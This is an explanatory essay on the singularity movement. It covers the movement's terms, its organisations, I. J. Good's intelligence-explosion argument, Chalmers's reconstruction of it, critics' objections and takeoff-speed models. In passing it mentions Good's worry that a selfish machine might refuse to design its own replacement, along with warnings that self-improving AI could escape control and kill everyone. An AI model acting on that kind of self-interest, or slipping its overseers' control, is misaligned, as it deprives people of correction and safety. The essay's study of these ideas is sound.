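# The singularity movement: its belief in self-improving machines and its attitudes to existential risk

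## The singularity movement, its terms and its organisations

The singularity movement is a loose network of programmers, writers, philosophers and entrepreneurs who expect technology to produce minds greater than human ones. They call this point the Singularity, and expect it to change human history so much that earlier ways of predicting it will fail. Most of them think it will come through artificial intelligence, when machines become good enough at designing machines to improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. The movement took shape in the 1990s on the mailing lists of the transhumanists, who want to use science to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. It had an institute by 2000 and an annual conference by 2006.

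The movement's members have never agreed on whether humanity would survive the singularity. Some expect it to end disease and death, while others expect extinction. Several of the gravest warnings have come from people who supplied the movement's ideas or built its organisations. These arguments are easy to confuse because the movement's two main terms, "singularity" and "singularitarian", have changed meaning as different people have used them.

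### Three meanings of "singularity"

The usual way of sorting the meanings of "singularity" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist and the movement's chief organiser in its early years. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he separated three schools of thought and gave each a "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The first school, accelerating change, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. People tend to expect the coming decades to bring only roughly as much change as past ones did. The discussion site LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started, gives the example that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them. In the strong form of this view, technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. Yudkowsky's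 leading example of an advocate was the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

The second meaning is an "event horizon", or a limit to prediction. Humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a future shaped by something cleverer would differ in kind from anything before it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. The strong claim is that the same holds for intelligence in general, which would make the future after the Singularity wholly unpredictable. Yudkowsky credited this school to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist.

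The third meaning is the intelligence explosion, a phrase from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with implants that made them cleverer would probably use them to design better implants. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process continues until it reaches physical limits.

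Yudkowsky drew these distinctions to argue that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. She contradicts the event horizon, because she claims to predict what happens after that point. She also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress driven by machine minds would outpace Moore's law.

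Even so, members often mixed the three together. Gordon Worley did this in a single answer in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for newcomers written in the movement's early years. He began with the shrinking gaps between language, the printing press, the digital computer and the Internet. He then described an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. He finished with a horizon beyond which everything is different.

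Part of the confusion comes from the word's history. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a reposted letter to a programmers' magazine, describes how its meaning changed. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity. Physicists took the term for the centre of a black hole, where their models break down, and Vinge borrowed it from them for the point where models of the future break down. The mathematical meaning then returned in a speculation that Yudkowsky called half-serious. If computing speed doubles every two years, and computers take over the research, the next doubling might take one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would grow without limit within that time. Others went on to use "singularity" for any graph that goes to infinity, including a curve fitted to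 world population that does so in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence.

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, traces it further back, to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that a colleague reported in 1958. Von Neumann had said that the ever-faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The two accounts are compatible, since von Neumann was talking about the pace of technology rather than what it would produce, which was Vinge's subject. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that did most to spread the idea, attributes the coming change to the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence", an explanation the movement has mostly kept.

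### Three definitions of "singularitarian"

Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He was an Extropian, a member of a strongly individualist branch of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More had named three years earlier. The word did not catch on at once. In a recollection quoted on an Alignment Forum page about the term, Yudkowsky says that Plus "didn't do much with it", and that when he himself decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. More's (2001) lexicon of Extropian terms, updated in December 2001, had an entry for "singularity" but listed "singularitarian" among the obvious words he had not yet added.

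Yudkowsky redefined "Singularitarian" to require action as well as belief. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable "and who works to that end". On its rough scale, a person who helps when the chance arises is 25% of the way there, one who looks for chances is 50%, and one who plans and creates them is 80%.

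Yudkowsky included two further conditions in his definition. The Singularity must be a natural event that people bring about with technology, so anyone who expects to reach it by ritual or prophecy is a "poser". A Singularitarian must also be willing to share whatever fate the event brings to everyone else. Someone who hopes to be the first to upload her mind into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind is, in his terms, a posthumanist rather than a Singularitarian. But members could picture the Singularity as an economic boom that ends poverty or as the conversion of the planet into computers, and they could reject most of his other principles and still call themselves Singularitarians.

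Kurzweil loosened the word "Singularitarian" again in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Near*, which brought the subject to a large public, he applied it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. LessWrong's entry *Singularitarianism* records this use and a still looser one, which covers everyone who predicts a singularity. It also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, possibly a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

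These definitions differ on whether a researcher who expects a singularity and dreads it is a singularitarian. Under Plus's definition she is, because belief is enough. She is under Kurzweil's as well, since a person who dreads the Singularity has certainly reflected on it. Under Yudkowsky's, it depends on what she does. He did not require enthusiasm. A member could favour only one kind of singularity, or think it merely better than the alternatives. He even accepted people who thought it would exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die with everyone else. She therefore qualifies if she works to bring about a version that people would survive, but not if she works to prevent the singularity altogether, however firmly she believes it is coming. Worley likewise wrote that a person can think the Singularity will occur without being a Singularitarian.

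Yudkowsky's definition does not require people to use the label or join a group. He held that each Singularitarian pursues the goal as her own and would carry on even if all the others died. An engineer who builds ever more capable AI and never uses the word therefore qualifies if she thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable for everyone and works towards it. She does not qualify if she does the job for the salary and has no opinion about where it leads, although her work may do more to bring the singularity about than that of any declared member. For Plus and Kurzweil, only what she thinks about the future matters, not her work.

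The choice of definition therefore partly determines the answer to any question about members' attitudes. Yudkowsky's 2000 definition includes only people who approve of the Singularity, so a poll of Singularitarians in his sense would find them in favour of it, however strong or weak the arguments for it were. From here on, "Singularitarian" on its own has that activist sense.

### From mailing lists to institutes

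The Extropians' mailing list was running by 1992, and the Singularity was one of many enthusiasms on it. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* covered what the Singularity was and when it would occur, alongside questions about nanotechnology, uploading and cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them). For two weeks in September 1998, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others debated the idea with Vinge on the list, starting with whether humans could understand the beings that came after them (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

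People who wanted to act on the idea soon started their own mailing lists. One opened in March 1999, and its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, restricted it to specific efforts and immediate choices and directed futuristic debate elsewhere. The SL4 list followed, named after the fourth and highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", which ranks people by how strange a future they can contemplate calmly.

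Participants disagreed even about what to call themselves. One asked for a vote on whether to say "Singularians" instead of "Singularitarians", and another jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *Re: Simplify!* that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. His disclaimer fits the libertarian temper of the lists, but it also meant that nobody had the authority to decide who belonged.

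Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to bring about the Singularity, and soon turned to how to make sure that a self-improving AI would be good for people.

The term "existential risk" came from the same milieu. In a 2002 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, defined it as a risk where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify under the second half of the definition, even if billions of people went on living under it. The first half refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to human beings, so it would not cover machines that killed everyone and then flourished, since they would themselves be intelligent life from Earth. Most people who use the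 term today mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which plainly includes such an outcome.

The institute reached a wider public through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it launched with Kurzweil in 2006 and ran until 2012. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a retrospective posted on LessWrong, the Summit was the institute's main means of publicity but never had much to do with its own work. Well-known speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and their presence lent the institute some credibility. Someone from the institute spoke about the intelligence explosion only occasionally.

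A second organisation with the word in its name, Singularity University, opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Kurzweil was one of its founders, and it aimed to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. *The Singularity Wars* reports that the university and the institute shared almost nothing except the word, and that they used even that differently, since Yudkowsky meant the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil meant accelerating change. Outsiders nevertheless took the two for branches of one organisation. At the end of 2012 the institute, which was at the centre of the activist movement, sold its name and the Summit to the university, and early in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

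### The boundary of the movement today

Few people now call themselves singularitarians, so it is hard to say who belongs to the movement. Fisher and Severini argue that the movement fell out of fashion while its assumptions spread, and that it profoundly influenced how many technical experts and futurists think about human-level AI. They call everyone who expects AI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide them into a strong camp, which thinks the transformation is inevitable, and a weak camp, which thinks it is likely. They say both camps still follow a pattern of reasoning that Vinge set in 1993, with three drivers of change: ever-faster technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition between people to get there first.

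Fisher and Severini's strongest examples are writers who avoid the movement's language. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and of a future that nobody can stop. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, distances himself from singularitarian ideas in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but they read him as treating exponential growth as beyond doubt. Bostrom, a subtler case, set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of experts about when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini reply that the experts had probably absorbed those arguments. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the response rate was only 31%.

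It is hard to dispute that the label has faded, but the claim about influence rests on thinner evidence. Fisher and Severini show that later writers argue as the singularitarians did, but a person who works with computers can get from Moore's law to exponential thinking without Vinge's influence. They also raise a reasonable concern about who chose to answer the surveys, as the pollsters had, but this does not show how many respondents took their views from the movement. It seems likely that the movement had some influence on later views, but the extent is unknown.

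How broadly people define the movement depends partly on what they want to show. Critics of the AI industry have a reason to define it broadly, because that ties powerful companies to a movement that many people regard as a religion for engineers, while company heads have a reason to define it narrowly enough to leave themselves out. Yudkowsky himself would struggle to meet the definition he wrote in 2000, because he now thinks self-improving AI will probably kill everyone and wants the work stopped. It seems more sensible to count as members those who share the belief and have some traceable tie to these circles, whether through a list, an institute, a summit or a book. People in AI companies who share only the belief are better described as the movement's heirs.

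The term "founder" also needs care, because the movement has had two kinds. Good and Vinge were originators, who supplied the ideas but ran no organisation to promote them. Good published his in 1965, decades before the movement existed. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil were organisers, who took up ideas already in print and built institutes, conferences and a readership around them.

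## Good's argument that machines will design better machines

The usual source for the belief that machines will design ever better machines is one short paragraph by I. J. Good. It comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper mostly about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps:

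1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

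Good had held the idea for some years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) he wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design an even better one, and an explosion would "clearly occur". He sketched a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than in any science before, but not infinitely fast.

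### From a better machine to an explosion

The first three steps follow almost entirely from Good's definition, since a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task also outdoes them at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers drew out a further consequence in *The Singularity* (2010), which grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. It can design better machines than people can, so it can design one better than itself.

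The fourth step needs more than this, because Good's definition compares the machine with people and not with other machines. Call the first ultraintelligent machine A, and the better machine it designs B. The definition guarantees that A can design a machine better than itself, but not that B can, because B might already be the best machine that anyone could design.

Even an endless series of improvements might not be fast. Suppose A takes a year to design B, B takes two years to design its successor, and the time keeps doubling. Every machine is better than the one before, but the tenth improvement arrives only after 1,023 years.

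The improvements might also add up to very little, as Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If a machine's intelligence starts at 100 on some scale and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, with each gain half the size of the last, the machine can improve itself forever without reaching 200.

In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". If it did, he hoped that specially bred men and women would bring about explosive progress instead. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. This was a reasonable bet, but he gave no argument for it, and earlier in the same paper he had already written that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow.

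### A reconstruction in three premises

Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is far more cautious than most of the movement's forecasts.

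For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but people can't extend it in this way, since getting better at it doesn't make their children more intelligent.

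The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and Chalmers adds the premise that Good left out. He calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. The thesis implies that this machine can design another at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as its human ancestors, which is Chalmers's example of a threshold for superintelligence. The thesis therefore only has to hold for one kind of machine over enough generations.

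This fills the gap between one better machine and a long series of them, but it rules out shrinking gains only by assumption. Drew McDermott, in one of the 26 articles in a symposium on the paper, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum size for each improvement. That is a fair defence of the logic, but it leaves open whether real machines would achieve improvements of that size.

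Proportionality does not determine how long each generation would take. To argue that the generations would come quickly, Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

Chalmers also makes every premise conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which he defines as anything that stops intelligent systems from using the abilities they have, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to go ahead. If a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would be empty, because its conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. He does not count a failure of proportionality as a defeater, because then the machines would lack the ability itself.

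Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will among people or machines. Good had worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. When Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether people would hold back, they agreed that the government would not block research on self-improving machines, because a foreign power might then build them first. Someone who accepts the whole argument and fears the result can still hope that people will choose to prevent it.

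### Intelligence as a single quantity

Good and Chalmers both rank machines by intelligence, which assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a piece published by the transhumanist think tank IEET, that Chalmers would not say what AI, AI+ or AI++ meant when he presented the argument in a talk. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but each definition uses the word "intelligent". The usual reason for speaking of general intelligence is that different mental abilities tend to correlate in humans, but they may not correlate in machines.

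Even with an agreed measure, whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the scale. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, illustrates this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) with a chess program whose score, I, lies between 0 and 1 and rises steadily until it reaches 1, which is perfect play. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − I), a score of 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and 1 becomes infinite. The program goes through a mathematical singularity on the new scale, although its play is the same whichever scale is used. Walsh makes the opposite point, that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

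Hutter also questions how far intelligence can increase. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast or clever they are. He and a colleague define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version of this definition has a maximum score, which belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum, but says he cannot rule it out. He still agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis, so his paper is better read as a warning about what "explode" could mean than as an argument against the idea.

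Chalmers replies without using the word "intelligence". He needs only a self-amplifying ability, which he calls G, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming might be an example. He also needs a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough, such as the ability to do science. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then G will explode and H will explode with it.

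This seems to meet the objection, but believers now have to show both that a particular ability amplifies itself and that the abilities they hope for or fear will follow from it. A machine that became vastly better at programming might still be mediocre at running a laboratory or winning an election. The problem of scale is also less serious than it looks, because people can ask what a machine can do instead of what it scores. For example, whether it can find a cure for a disease does not depend on the choice of units.

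### The human level as a starting point

Few of the more recent critics deny that human-level AI is possible. Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that anything special will happen when they do, because he sees human intelligence as a range on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Believers reply that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh answers that they are assuming what they need to prove, since nobody yet knows whether humans are clever enough to design a machine that could start the process.

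Chalmers has two answers. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans could create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further. He also notes that a system well below the human level could start the process if it could improve itself, which is the movement's idea of a seed AI. This second answer largely concedes Walsh's point that the human level is nothing special. The process depends on how good a system is at improving AI, and a machine could reach the necessary level before or long after it matches people at everything else.

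### General ability and design skill

If the argument depends on skill at designing AI, one objection is that this skill may not grow with general intelligence. The objection doesn't apply to Good's first machine, which by definition surpasses people at everything, but it does apply to Chalmers's AI+, since a system could be more intelligent than any human overall and still be an ordinary engineer.

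Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for proportionality. He says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but that it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done what he did, which suggests that intelligence and design skill are different. It is also unclear that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, because Turing's work is itself a reason to think he was an exceptional designer. Thorstad's other objection is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that gains would stay large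 over many generations.

Walsh draws a related distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving at it. People find it much easier to get better at chess or French than to get better at learning. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had become far better at recognising speech and images, but that none of this had improved deep learning itself, which still relied on human researchers. That evidence is now dated, because AI systems do part of the work of AI research. The distinction still holds, however, because a system that writes good code for researchers may not be able to find a better way for machines to learn.

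A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences made a similar point with a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers thought worth taking seriously. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Almost nobody would believe this, although it has the same form as Good's argument. The parody probably fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains limit what anyone can learn. A believer can sensibly reply that machine designers do not have to work with a fixed brain, but this reply relies on facts about machines, so Good's argument cannot succeed on its form alone.

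### Whether improvements get harder to find

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the assumption that growth would stay rapid for long enough to matter. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending far more money and hiring far more people as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

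Discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made, and this would affect machine researchers as well as human ones. But Thorstad allows that machines would cope more easily with the growing amount that a researcher has to know.

This is the most serious objection to proportionality, but it isn't decisive. Chip research became much harder, yet progress continued because the effort grew quickly enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion the machines would supply the effort, and each generation would provide more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether their ability grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad himself notes that several models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity. His evidence shows that explosive growth is not the natural default, but it cannot show whether ability or difficulty would grow faster.

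Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The games are weak evidence for this. Researchers measure playing strength by Elo rating, on which equal steps multiply the odds of winning by equal amounts, so a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in the odds. Walsh and Hutter warned that the choice of scale can mislead in this way, and here it weakens the sceptic's argument. The choice of scale is also a problem for believers. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad says few people would conclude that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

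### Factories, experiments and physical limits

A machine with excellent ideas would still have to test them and build things. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly and could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Designing a new AI involves experiments on real computers, and better computers require mines, power stations and factories, which take time to build however intelligent the designer is.

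This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion that takes a few days, but a weaker one to an explosion that takes decades, because AI research that went ten times faster would still fit a century of progress into ten years. The tenth of the work that stays slow might also shrink, since a clever designer would look for ways to do without the experiments or the new factory.

An intelligence explosion could leave humans behind even if physical limits eventually stopped it. Nothing grows forever, and Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. World population had been growing ever faster when a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. How far machines could surpass humans depends on how far above us the limits are. Chalmers thinks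 evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the limit of what physics allows. Walsh, who stresses such limits, agrees that there is no reason to place humans close to them, but he sees no strong reason to place the limits far above us either.

### A machine that only designs chips

A system that beats every human at designing computer chips but can do nothing else would not meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because it would not surpass people at every intellectual activity. It would plainly satisfy his other two premises, though, since chip design is an intellectual activity and the system would design better chips than people can. This leaves open whether such a system could still set off an intelligence explosion.

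Suppose a system designs a series of chips, each twice as fast as the last, and moves onto each new chip once it is made. Every design takes the same amount of work. The first takes a year, and the factory needs a further year to make each chip. The first generation then takes two years, the second a year and a half, and the third a year and a quarter. After ten generations, the system does the design work that first took a year in less than nine hours, but it still waits a year for the factory. Chips then double in speed about once a year, which is impressive progress but does not keep accelerating. Worley's guide for newcomers describes a similar AI, which designs each processor in half the time of the last, but its account works only if making a processor takes negligible time.

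The system also fails Chalmers's test of self-amplification, at least in its simple form. Its chips make it faster, but he does not count speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. However, some programs give better answers when they have more computing power, so faster chips might also make the system a better designer. Hutter notes that on complicated problems many of these programs stop improving before they reach the best answer. For a lasting effect, someone would have to improve the software, which the system cannot do.

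A system that could only design chips could still contribute to an explosion by supplying people and other machines with faster chips. Those people and machines would do the rest of the work, so they would determine the pace. An equally narrow system that could only do AI research would be a much better candidate, even though it also fails Good's definition, because it would work directly on what makes it capable, as Chalmers's version of the argument requires. An explosion therefore does not require a machine that surpasses people at everything.

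### Secure steps and open questions

The parts of Good's argument that follow from his definition are secure because they involve few claims about the world. A machine that surpasses people at everything could design better machines than people can, and if people built it, it could improve on itself at least once. Whether such a machine can exist is an empirical question, though most of these critics accept that it can.

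Whether one improvement leads to an explosion is also an empirical question. Nobody can work out from definitions whether cleverer machines will be proportionately better at AI research, whether their ability will grow faster than the difficulty of the problems, or how long they will have to wait for experiments and factories. Much also depends on how fast the process has to be. A machine that doubled in intelligence every two years would take twenty years to become a thousand times more intelligent. Thorstad points out that most authors have something quicker in mind, but that pace would satisfy Chalmers, who asks only for "within decades". Thorstad could therefore be right that the movement's favourite scenario is improbable, and Chalmers could still be right about the eventual outcome.

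Members have tended to treat the argument's least secure step as obvious. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable. The symposium on Chalmers's paper included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, and about fifteen of its 26 articles were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the articles concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. Some members hedged the conclusion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), also writing from the Singularity Institute, said only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion "may" follow soon after.

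## Disagreements within the movement over how self-improvement would unfold

Members who agree that machines will design better machines still disagree about where the improvement would take place. It could happen inside a single program, in the processors that run it, in human brains joined to computers, or across a whole economy. The answer affects the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence. A hard takeoff would take hours to months, and a soft one years or decades. In the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues, Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from many small computer processes spread over a network. He thought the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

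### A program that rewrites its own code

The most detailed early scheme is *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). It centres on a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, and then uses its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky modelled it on Eurisko, a program the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could alter them, including the ones it used to alter others. It produced new results in fields from game-playing to chip design, and Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI.

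The plan had five main stages:

1. Programmers create a new language, Flare, in which programs and data share a format that an AI can easily read and annotate.
2. They build a simple AI that helps businesses to write and debug software. Copies of it exchange useful heuristics over the Internet.
3. The AI learns to translate programs between any two languages, including the machine code that processors run. It can then read and optimise its own code.
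4. Researchers explain to a more advanced version how its design works and why, and give it the goal of thinking better.
5. This version redesigns itself past the human level and develops nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky expected the nanotechnology to take a couple of days.

Yudkowsky, the movement's chief organiser, doubted that the third stage would be enough to start an explosion. A program that optimises code can make itself run faster, but if it still applies the same methods, a second pass gains almost nothing. He expected the result to be a superbly optimised design without any wholly new ideas, and thought a seed AI would also need some creativity. He had a similar worry about the AIs that exchanged heuristics, which might find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting afterwards. He therefore recognised the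 problem of diminishing returns, but he raised it about the early stages and not about the seed AI itself.

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would pass through the human level quickly. Evolution produced human intelligence but could not redesign itself, so he saw no reason why a program that could should level off at the same point. He also argued that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, which suggested to him that programming ability rises sharply near the human level. The first argument gives a decent reason to doubt that progress would stop at our level, but it doesn't show how fast the program would pass it. The second is very weak, because there is no evidence of how well Neanderthals could have programmed. Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong, in which case the project would have to announce a merely human-level AI and "hope for the best".

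The plan for who would do the work also changed. At first it relied on an entire industry, with volunteers improving the basic design and companies paying for applications. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that a small private team might be enough, because he now thought a seed AI would need fewer resources. This brought the plan closer to the scenario he and Hanson later disagreed about, in which a single project suddenly overtakes everyone else.

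### An AI that designs faster processors

Worley's guide for newcomers describes a hardware loop in which each processor is twice as fast as the last and so halves the time needed to design the next. The loop works only if every doubling takes the same amount of design work, and the result changes a great deal if later doublings are harder.

Suppose the first doubling takes 24 months, and each later doubling needs *g* times as much design work as the one before. The AI also works twice as fast each time, so each interval is *g*/2 times as long as the last. If *g* is less than 2, the intervals shrink and add up to 24/(1 − *g*/2) months.

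| *g* | First four intervals, in months | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 12, 6, 3 | just under 4 years | 48 months |
| 1.5 | 24, 18, 13.5, 10.1 | about 7½ years | 96 months |
| 2 | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 20 years | no limit |
| 3 | 24, 36, 54, 81 | about 227 years | no limit |

Worley's version is the first row. In the second row, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and progress still speeds up. When the work doubles each time, it exactly cancels the gain in speed, which leaves steady exponential growth. When it triples, the AI keeps improving, but each step takes longer than the last. Taken literally, the finite totals in the first two rows would make a processor infinitely fast, so the assumptions must fail before then, for instance because the AI has to wait for a factory to make each chip.

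Recent work on takeoff expresses the same idea with a parameter, *r*, the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI systems do the research, progress accelerates only when *r* is greater than 1. In the example, cumulative effort eventually grows *g*-fold for each doubling of speed, so *r* is 1/log₂*g*. It is about 1.7 when *g* is 1.5, exactly 1 when *g* is 2, and about 0.6 when *g* is 3. When *g* is 1, the research never gets harder, so *r* has no finite value.

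The history of chips suggests that *r* is roughly 5, far above the threshold. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites covers about 21 doublings, at one every two years, so each doubling took roughly 1.15 times as much research as the last. Research can therefore become much harder over the decades without preventing acceleration, provided that the researchers speed up along with the chips. Chips improved at a roughly constant rate because human researchers did not speed up with them.

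Finney and colleagues had already argued about such a loop in 1998, when Hanson criticised a version of it in one of Yudkowsky's essays. Hanson argued that if the pace of chip design depended on how much thought went into it, twice as many chip researchers should halve the time chip performance took to double, which he thought no one would expect. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

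Hanson's objection is weaker than it looks, because adding researchers is different from speeding them up. Some steps in a project have to wait for others, so doubling the number of people rarely halves the time. A team that thought twice as fast would finish its thinking in half the time, although its experiments and factories would be no faster. Sullivan's objection applies to loops that include people, because people set the pace, but it has little bearing on a loop without them.

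Yudkowsky, who had helped popularise the hardware loop, replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast, and that nothing justified its assumption that the doublings would go on forever. The loop also included only increases in speed and left out increases in intelligence, which he thought mattered more. Worley likewise believed that better software was the key to the Singularity, and that computing power would mainly affect when a hard takeoff became possible.

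### Kurzweil's law and the merger with machines

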